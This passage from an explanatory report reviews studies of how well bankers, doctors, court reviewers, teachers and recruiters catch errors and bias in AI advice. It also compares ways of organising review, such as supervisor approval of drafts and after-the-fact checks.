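
The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. The bankers therefore corrected roughly 13 or 14 of the AI's mistakes per 100 recommendations and added roughly 16 or 17 of their own. Because there were so few bankers, the data are compatible with anything from a loss in accuracy of about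 8 points to a gain of about 2.

The bankers had a clearer effect on customers. In October and November 2021, 130 people visiting two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, once before and once after they saw advice. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and a second group learned that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group saw the banker's advice with no mention of the AI.

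On the four loans for which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, a banker's involvement raised the rate by 15.5 percentage points. The effect was 21 points on the riskier loans, but smaller and not statistically significant on the less risky ones.

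Customers seemed to follow the banker for reasons other than expecting better advice. Those who thought the banker had worked alone followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI, so the combination of banker and AI did not explain their choice. Yang and colleagues then ran an online experiment in 2024, with 87 people in the final analysis. Everyone received identical advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. People again followed it more when a banker was involved. This was explained by emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on the adviser, rather than by expectations about accuracy. This evidence is weaker than the results from the branches. The unadjusted difference, 71% against 65%, was not statistically significant, so the finding depends on adjusting for the participants' characteristics and first choices.

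In the bank, the extra trust helped customers because the advice was right on seven of the ten loans. If that trust applied equally to good and bad advice, a customer would follow about 1.1 more good recommendations out of ten (0.155 × 7) and about 0.5 more bad ones (0.155 × 3). If the advice were right on only three loans, the two numbers would swap and the extra trust would hurt the customer. Yang and colleagues warn that customers could be worse off where the AI is unreliable, because they would trust advice they ought to discount.

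A firm could therefore make its AI advice more persuasive by putting a banker's name on it, even if the banker never catches a mistake. In the Bayreuth experiment described earlier, a chatbot steered people at least as well as human advisers did. But that chatbot argued with investors in conversation, whereas the bank's customers only read a recommendation and a description of who had made it.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

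Many primary care doctors use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The doctor is supposed to correct each draft before sending it. In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in which about 20 doctors handled such drafts, some with planted errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address the errors.

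In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, yet 75% considered the drafts safe to use. If they sent about 40% of the faulty drafts unedited and missed the errors in about 67%, they must have edited roughly a quarter and still left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to see whether doctors are checking drafts would therefore overestimate how well they catch errors.

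Doctors may not use most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used the drafts at a rate of only 19.4%, although better instructions to the model raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review. Low use means fewer faulty drafts reach patients, but the usage rate does not show how carefully staff checked the drafts they sent.

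Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors at a rural health system. The researchers compared AI-written replies with doctors' real ones and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing an AI draft than they would have spent writing the reply themselves. If so, a doctor in a hurry has a reason to stop editing before the draft is right.

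### Doctors and faulty diagnoses

Training in the use of AI does not reliably protect doctors from its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

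Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% in the group with errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the doctors lost about 28 points on those cases if both groups did equally well on the rest. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

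Experienced professionals catch more AI errors than beginners do, but they can still miss most of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

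*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more encouraging result. In this trial, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, Google's medical AI system. Cardiologists who supervised the system mostly identified such hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. The cardiologists often described the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. Some of these are easy to check against the patient's file, unlike a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The 6.5% also comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they missed.

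### Checking court files against quoted evidence

A study at the Superior Court of Los Angeles suggests that people check AI recommendations better when they can see the evidence. The court reviews up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which are rulings for the creditor because the debtor has not responded. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond, so the court's review is often the only check on the creditor's claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they developed, based on GPT-4.1, for the staff who review these requests. The assistant recommends whether a case meets each of seven legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. It also quotes the relevant passage and links to its page in the case file, which averages 55 pages.

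Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with an AI assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for students without it, and were 25.9% faster. They also made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment. Finding either fact in a long file takes time, but a reader who is shown the right page can confirm it quickly.

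The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted some that unaided students had avoided. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the differences were not statistically significant. The caseworkers were much less accurate than their best chatbots. One likely reason is that the students had the evidence in front of them, while the caseworkers had to rely on memory.

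The assistant was less useful when the students had to reason about the evidence. To show that a creditor owns a debt, the file must contain proof of every sale of the debt from one company to the next. Six of the reviewed cases lacked this proof, and students found only half of them, with or without the assistant. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The students were also new to the work, while court staff may have reviewed hundreds of such files.

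### Does it matter that the error comes from an AI?

People sometimes miss errors in a suggestion because they pay it too little attention, whoever made it. To separate this from deference to AI, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a piece of schoolwork. Some learned that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong, either too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (it deserved 2). Teachers could easily work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

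When teachers were given a mark that was too harsh, their own marks ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought the harsh one came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, that distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the mark they were given was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

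The AI label therefore explains only a small part of the problem. The suggested mark was 3 points off, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still ended up more than a point from the fair mark. The AI label added about 0.3 points to that error. Many teachers probably started from the suggested 5 and did not move far enough from it, which psychologists call anchoring. The published comparison has no group that marked the same work without a suggestion, so it cannot show how large this effect was.

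Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou's explanation that people read strictness in an AI as competence. This explanation is uncertain because the teachers rated the AI's ability only after they had given their marks, and may have chosen their ratings partly to justify those marks. They also rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when its mark was harsh. If the asymmetry carries over to other advice, a caseworker might let a wrong "you don't qualify" stand more often than a wrong "you qualify", which would leave clients without money they are entitled to.

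Deference to the AI's harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. These group differences are less certain than the main result. Still, employers have little reason to assume that the staff who are keenest to use AI will be the best at reviewing its output.

### Errors that take knowledge to see

Some errors are much easier to see than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The participants were online workers, not professionals in the field, but they could see each table and the rules for reading it on the screen. The researchers had planted several types of error in the figures.

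| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Right table, but wrong year or category | 77% |
| Figure that broke one of the rules for reading the table | 31% |

Participants could find a mistyped number by comparing it with the table. They had to understand a rule to find a figure that broke it, and most missed the problem even though the rule was on the screen. In one table, the AI's figure was right, but confirming this required knowing two ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Benefits and tax rules create similar difficulties. A caseworker with the guide open can easily see that a chatbot has written $300 instead of $30, but may not see that it has applied the limit to the wrong kind of payment.

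The 2026 medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI's answer when it is harder to verify independently. The errors that professionals are most likely to miss are therefore probably those their clients could not have found either.

### Effort, bonuses and first impressions

Beck and colleagues also tested whether requiring people to correct the AI's figures affects how many errors they catch. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They let more errors through, as one would expect of people avoiding extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants. The extra step may have deterred some people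 from reporting real errors and made others realise that their suspicion was mistaken.

For a doctor or caseworker, rejecting AI advice usually means much more work than typing one number. A doctor who rejects a draft has to write another reply, and a caseworker has to find the right rule. If even a small effort makes people report fewer errors, a larger one could have a larger effect, although Beck and colleagues did not vary the amount of effort.

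Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by being among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to win. More effort would also not help someone who does not understand the rule.

First impressions did not matter either. Participants who saw three correct figures from the AI first treated the next seven in the same way as those who saw three wrong ones. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose students learned to distrust a bad AI only if they saw the correct answers. A reviewer who does not recognise the first three errors has no reason to become more careful. Beck and colleagues note that other studies have found that people rely more on an AI when its strengths appear before its weaknesses. The order may therefore matter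 when people can tell how well the AI is doing.

Attitudes to AI had the strongest association with performance. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about these attitudes a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who liked it let more errors through. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but this had little effect on their overall accuracy because four of the last seven figures were wrong. If the AI had been more accurate, the same scepticism could have lowered their accuracy.

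### Rare errors and little time

Errors were far more common in most of these experiments than a professional would expect at work. They affected half of the cases in the Pakistani trial and 30% of the later mammograms. Suppose an AI tool is wrong in 1 of 50 answers and each answer takes four minutes to check. A reviewer would come across an average of one error every 200 minutes. If they missed two thirds of the errors, as the doctors with the patient messages did, they would catch one every ten hours. Most of that time would seem wasted, and it would be natural to check less carefully.

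Some evidence suggests that people check AI advice less carefully when the AI is usually right. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters judged CVs less well when they trusted a high-performing AI too much, which Dell'Acqua called falling "asleep at the wheel". The experiments with many planted errors may therefore overstate how alert professionals would be with a good AI. They may also understate it, because the researchers often chose particularly plausible errors and participants knew that no real client would suffer from their mistakes.

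Reviewers also have less time at work than in most experiments. The Los Angeles court's staff spend an average of four minutes on each debt case and must verify more than a dozen requirements in that time. Worledge and colleagues gave their students up to ten minutes, and the research assistants who established the right answers took 14.1 minutes on average. At that pace, the court's 30,000 cases a year would take about 7,050 hours of staff time instead of 2,000.

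The court, reviewing in a hurry and without AI, had rejected none of the 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Students without the assistant rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. They had a checklist as well as more time, so time alone does not explain the difference. But their results suggest that the court's staff could find more of these defects under better conditions.

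People do not always read carefully, even without clients waiting. In the caseworker experiment, 37% of participants failed an attention check that told them to choose a particular wrong answer. The check was demanding, and those who failed it did not score significantly worse on the other questions. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers normally have many other demands on their attention.

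### Fluent answers and explanations

Okumura's argument that fluent text makes wrong advice more credible may apply to professionals too. Sarah Preum, a researcher on the Dartmouth study, says that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". However, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the effect of fluency on automation bias as plausible but not directly tested in the studies it reviewed. The radiologists deferred to wrong suggestions that consisted only of a category on a scale, so people can defer to an AI without any persuasive text.

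A model can explain a wrong answer convincingly, so its explanation may not help a professional tell whether the answer is right. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which free-form explanations made people rely more on incorrect recommendations. This problem was smaller when the explanations helped people check the answer against evidence, which is why the court's assistant quotes the case file.

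Professionals may also benefit from a signal about which answers to doubt, which a general warning doesn't give them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 doctors and planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half of the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

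## Can human reviewers remove bias as well as factual error?

Reviewers sometimes reduce bias in AI advice, but less dependably than many people hope. *Better together*, a review of research on human oversight and the EU's AI Act, lists three common arguments that oversight makes AI fairer, one of which is that it reduces bias and error. The experimental evidence that it reduces bias is mixed. Reviewers usually see one answer at a time, which is often enough to find a false statement but seldom enough to detect unequal treatment.

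### Why one case is not enough

A caseworker can check a $30 limit against the state's guide, but no guide shows whether an AI treats men and women alike. Suppose an AI recommends 55% of men and 50% of equally qualified women for a job interview. A reviewer who reads a rejected woman's file will probably find the rejection reasonable, because the AI also rejected 45% of the men, some with similar files.

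The gap appears only when someone counts. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 50% and 55%, n is about 1,560. A reviewer who saw ten men and ten women a day would need 156 working days to see that many, and would have to remember the results. A gap between 50% and 70% would take only about 90 cases in each group, but that is still too many to compare from memory.

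A reviewer who sees only a few cases can also perceive bias where there is none. If an AI recommends half of all applicants regardless of sex, a reviewer who sees 20 men and 20 women will find a gap of at least 15 percentage points between their recommendation rates about four times in ten, by chance.

### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a biased AI when they know about the bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues presented the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2024, and gave more detail in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

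First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. To measure how well they worked, the researchers had them add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To measure how well they repaid loans, the researchers gave them 100 units of experimental money, tripled it, and let them decide how much of the 300 to give back. The researchers then trained two AIs to predict the results. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly.

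In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the same two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. All of them earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. The researchers told those with an AI which characteristics it favoured, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

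The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. They also rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite the warning.

The professionals relied so little on either AI that the experiment had limited room to show a preference for the fair one. They also had a reason to prefer the generic AI, because it was more accurate. Bankers who always followed it would have got back about 120 units per loan, compared with 115 for the fair AI. The bankers actually got back 107 to 110, about the same as without AI. Their equal reliance on the two AIs therefore doesn't prove they were indifferent to fairness, but it shows that a warning and a chance to override were not enough to make them treat the two differently.

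Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. The fair AI removed this tendency, and the generic AI, according to the ECAI paper, turned it into discrimination against women. In the longer report, this reversal appears among male professionals, and the effect is weaker among female ones. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, while the fair AI left German professionals' bias against Italians unchanged.

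Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had been right. They also thought they were better than an AI at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. A sample of 13 volunteers cannot show how common these views are, but the interviews suggest why a reviewer might notice discrimination and still let it pass if it seemed to serve the company.

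### How overrides let in the reviewer's own bias

A reviewer must be free to override an AI to correct it, but can also use that freedom to discriminate. In the Commission's experiment, professionals were less likely to choose applicants from the other country. Their stated preferences for women or Italians also affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. A fair AI therefore neither cancelled nor strengthened the preferences of the person using it. Some researchers had feared it might strengthen them by giving prejudiced people a more accurate starting point.

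Suppose a fair AI recommends half of all German and half of all Italian applicants. A reviewer rejects 10% of the recommended Germans and 20% of the recommended Italians, each time with a plausible reason, such as a weak interview. That leaves 45% of all German applicants and 40% of all Italian applicants. The gap comes entirely from the human check, and it can't be detected by looking at any single rejection.

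People can pass on an AI's prejudice without sharing it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AIs whose recommendations favoured certain races. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The gap between this 90% and the Commission's 55% suggests that reliance depends heavily on the task, so neither figure is a good guide to how reviewers behave in general.

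An AI's bias can also interact with ordinary mistakes in human reasoning. One is base rate neglect, the tendency to overlook how common something is. Suppose 1% of the women at a breast screening have cancer, and the mammogram detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women it flags have cancer, but even doctors sometimes put the figure at 80%.

Von Felten and colleagues studied this interaction with 46 people, who decided whether each of 120 fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. They made each diagnosis first without AI advice and then again with it. For half the patients, the advice came from a model trained on balanced data, and for the other half from a model trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers chose the cases so that both models were right half the time and differed only in their pattern of errors.

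Compared with balanced advice, the skewed advice doubled the odds that people chose dengue over a cold, although they had read that dengue was very rare in Europe. Over time, they also became more likely to choose dengue before they saw the advice. Yet when they were wrong and the skewed model was right, they switched to its answer 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. Some people had probably noticed the bias and started ignoring the advice, which protected them from some errors but also made them miss useful corrections.

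Some of these rejections were sensible. Dengue was far more common among the test patients than in the description participants had read, so a careful person would have doubted many correct diagnoses of dengue. The model was also wrong half the time, so participants had more reason to start disregarding its advice than users of most real systems do.

### Keeping the bias after the AI is gone

The drift towards dengue suggests that people can learn a bias from an AI. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether they keep it. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

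In an experiment with 199 people, those who had used the AI still misclassified 18% of these images after it was switched off, compared with 5% among people who had never used it. In another experiment, with 197 people, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards, even though 80.7% of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes. Practising without the AI first did not protect people, as their error rate on these images rose from 7% to 37% once they had its advice.

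*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found a similar drift. People judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and exactly half of the sets were sadder. Before working with an AI, participants called 49.9% of the sets sad. The AI called about 65% of them sad, and by the last block of trials with it, participants called 61.4% sad before they saw its answer. Another group, which saw other people's answers instead, showed no significant drift, partly because those answers were less biased.

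People can learn good judgement in the same way. In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, an accurate AI made people's own estimates more accurate. A biased AI influenced people just as much as the accurate one, but they believed it had influenced them less.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the tissue task and found that a general warning about possible errors and biases reduced the bias people adopted from the AI. Warned participants still made more errors than people who had worked without an AI throughout. General warnings have done little in some other experiments, but here anyone who looked closely at the image could see the right answer. A warning is less useful to reviewers when the bias isn't visible in what they are shown.

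These were simple visual tasks, and participants were tested without the AI straight after working with it, so the results do not show how long a professional would keep a bias. But they do make a common sign of success, a reviewer correcting an AI less and less often, harder to interpret, because the AI may have improved or the reviewer may have come to share its bias.

### Recruiters who narrowed a gap

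The best contrary evidence comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which analysed 58,765 real vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could review these and then search for more, or skip them and search by themselves. They did not see candidates' names, photos or gender.

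The table shows a woman's chance of being selected divided by a man's. A ratio of 1 would mean that women and men in the database had the same chance.

| How candidates were selected | Women's chance ÷ men's chance |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| AI's top recommendations, vacancies where recruiters looked at them | 0.710 |
| Recommended candidates whom recruiters contacted | 0.791 |
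| Recruiters searching without the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters using the recommendations and then searching | 0.854 |

Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed. The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may therefore reflect the kind of job. The rise from 0.710 to 0.791 is stronger evidence because both figures come from the same vacancies.

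Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. Gender was hidden, so they would have had to guess it from the rest of the CV. Or they may have used criteria that favoured men less than the AI's did. The AI may have learned its bias from the period when recruiters still saw names and photos.

Hiding gender may also help explain why these recruiters did better than the professionals in the Commission's experiment, who saw each applicant's gender alongside the AI's grade for it. The recruiters could also look for other candidates, while the professionals had to pick one of two. Even so, the recruiters did not close the gap. The ratio also does not show whether the women and men in the database were equally qualified for each job. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result.

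### Methods that can find bias

The most direct method is a paired test, which changes one attribute of a request. The salary experiment described earlier did this with candidates' names and pronouns. *Invisible Filters* (2025) cites another by Wilson and Caliskan, in which language models disadvantaged CVs with Black or female names although the rest of the text was identical.

Pairing also greatly reduces the number of cases an auditor needs. Suppose changing the name reverses the recommendation for 5% of CVs, always against women. About 160 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias, while an unpaired comparison would need 1,560 cases in each group. Pairing removes the other differences between applicants from the comparison. If names made no difference, six reversals would all go the same way only about 3% of the time, so six in the same direction would be evidence of bias.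 If the AI's answers also vary at random, so that 10% of the pairs go against women and 5% against men, the auditor needs about 470 pairs.

A paired test finds only the biases its designer thought to test for. *Linguistic Triggers* cites research by Raghavan and colleagues showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when they have no data on who belongs to it. For instance, an AI that marks down career breaks could reject more mothers without seeing a name. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found a bias unrelated to sex or race, which is that language models prefer CVs they wrote themselves. In simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. *BiasLab* tested models with opposite framings of the same question and found that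 they uniformly favoured the use of AI in hiring, so an employer should not rely on a chatbot's opinion about whether to use it.

A paired test of the AI also does not measure what people do with its advice. To measure that, an auditor can pool the final decisions and compare the rates for each group, as Kaya and Bogers did. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wrote in 2025 that human oversight is effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", including fairness. A pooled audit can measure that impact directly.

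Pooled audits require data on which group each person belongs to. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 to prevent discrimination, which also made discrimination harder to measure. Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names. Their method was almost always accurate when it gave an answer, but it gave none for 5.5% of people and allowed only for men and women. Ethnicity or disability would be much harder to infer. Outside auditors may not get the data at all, because companies selling hiring software often disclose little about how it works, as *Invisible Filters* notes.

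An overall rate can also hide gaps in opposite directions. At Jobindex, women were over-represented among the contacted candidates in 13 of 87 job categories and under-represented in the rest, including childcare, where most of the CVs were from women. Such a gap may come from the AI, the reviewer or a real difference in qualifications, so someone still has to read individual cases to find the cause.

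An auditor can use records of overrides to check whether the reviewer is the cause. In the earlier example, the reviewer rejected 10% of the recommended Germans and 20% of the recommended Italians. An auditor looking only at final decisions would need about 1,500 applicants from each country to detect the resulting gap of 5 percentage points. Comparing override rates takes only about 200 recommended applicants from each country, or about 400 applicants from each if the AI recommends half. Gaudeul and colleagues propose reviewing overrides for this reason, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

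This method misses bias that the reviewer accepts. A reviewer who approves every recommendation of a discriminatory AI leaves no overrides to examine. Written reasons for overrides may not help much either, because people do not always know what influenced them. In the Commission's experiment, the professionals' reported reliance on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it.

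Reviewers from the groups affected may recognise problems that others would not think to test for, such as a question that assumes an applicant has no children. There is some evidence that they are also harder to sway. In the Commission's experiment, the AI that favoured men had less effect on female professionals than on male ones. But the AI that favoured Germans also turned Italian professionals against Italian applicants, and women were about as prejudiced against women as men were. Like other reviewers, those from affected groups also see one case at a time, so they are probably more useful for choosing what an audit should measure than as a substitute for the audit.

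## How can review of AI advice be organised?

An organisation that wants people to check AI advice has to decide when reviewers see each answer and what they can do about it. Reviewers can approve answers before anyone uses them, or check them after users have read them. The organisation can also leave the checking to users, or have a person and an AI judge the same question separately. The table gives an example of each arrangement.

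| Arrangement | Example | Who checks, and when | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Caddy, for advisers at a British charity | A supervisor, before the adviser sees the answer | About 4 minutes |
| Checking after release | CataractBot, for eye patients in India | A doctor or hospital coordinator, after the patient has the answer | 9 seconds for the answer, 2 hours 40 minutes for the check |
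| No reviewer | GOV.UK Chat, for the British public | The user, by following links to the sources | About 11 seconds |
| Independent judgement | Hybrid confirmation tree | A second person, if the first person and the AI disagree | Depends on the second person |

Caddy, CataractBot and GOV.UK Chat have served real users. The evidence for the hybrid confirmation tree comes from recombining judgements that people and AIs had made in other studies.

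### Approval before release

Citizens Advice is a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on matters such as benefits, debt and housing. Trainee advisers who could not answer a client's question used to ask a supervisor over chat, but supervisors could not keep up as demand grew. The group of offices in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford therefore worked with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team, to develop Caddy, which drafts the replies that supervisors would otherwise write.

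Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how supervisors review answers drafted by Caddy, an AI tool. The adviser types a question into the office's usual chat software. Caddy searches two trusted websites, GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, edits it if necessary, and approves or rejects it. The adviser sees the answer only after approval, then explains it to the client in their own words. The answer therefore passes through two people before it reaches the client, and the adviser can still ask about the client's circumstances.

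i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial that compared advisers who had it with a control group who did not. The results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Supervisors passed on 80% of the drafts without revision, and an approved answer usually arrived within four minutes. Stanford Law School gives the earlier response time as ten minutes, which would make the reduction 60%, though its article calls it 50%. i.AI's *Caddy* reports that advisers with the tool were twice as likely to be confident in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem.

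The 80% is an approval rate, and the accuracy of the drafts could be higher or lower. If supervisors caught every faulty draft and left every sound one alone, 20% of the drafts were faulty. If they caught only half of the faulty ones, 40% were faulty, and a quarter of the approved drafts (20 out of 80) were wrong. In the simulation described earlier, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed more than half of the faulty ones. But supervisors may also revise a correct draft to add something useful, so the drafts may have been more accurate than 80% suggests.

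The time saving is the most reliable result because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers. The other two results depend on what advisers said about their own work, and the experiments with film questions showed that more confidence is not always a good sign. Expert checks on a sample of the advice that clients in both groups received would be more informative.

Some rejections had identifiable causes. The two websites did not always cover specialised benefits and debt cases, and Caddy did worse on vague questions. The developers planned to add sources, train advisers to write better questions and have Caddy ask for missing details.

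Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, has tested a similar arrangement for letters that confirm the advice a client has received. *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that more than 45% of the AI-drafted letters were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed only two or three minutes of editing. The two pilots each involved 20 advisers and produced 191 and 370 letters (Money Advice Trust, 2026). The share of unchanged drafts was lower than Caddy's, but the two are not directly comparable, because a letter about a whole conversation contains more to correct than an answer to one question. If the advisers had spoken to the client themselves, they also had an advantage over most reviewers, because they could compare the letter with what they remembered.

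Approving answers before release takes staff time, and there is pressure to do less of it. In the Caddy pilot, some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting for a supervisor. Stuart Pearson, who presented Caddy for Citizens Advice, defended the supervisor's role as "a crucial safeguard" in *Building Caddy* (2025), an interview published by the Scottish charities' organisation SCVO. But he also said there were plans to automate answers that were consistently correct.

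One of Caddy's original principles was that a supervisor must review every answer. By 2026, more than 40 local offices were using it, and i.AI's *Building better frontline services* describes it as sending answers for human checks "when needed". The trial results apply to the version in which a supervisor reviewed every answer. Checking only some answers could work just as well if someone can reliably tell which ones need it, but it isn't clear that simple questions can go unchecked, because in the Los Angeles experiment wrong suggestions harmed caseworkers' performance most on easy questions.

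### Answer first, check later

Patients at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore could ask CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot, about cataract surgery. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) analyses 24 weeks of its use. Of the 550 patients and attendants, such as relatives, who signed up, 318 used it and sent 1,992 messages. Five doctors and two patient coordinators checked the chatbot's answers.

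CataractBot answers in about nine seconds, using only information chosen by the hospital, and marks the answer as unverified. If it finds nothing relevant in that information, it replies that it doesn't know. It sends medical questions to the patient's surgeon, and questions about things like appointments and insurance to a coordinator. The surgeon or coordinator sees the question, the answer and some details about the patient, and has to say whether the answer is "accurate and complete".

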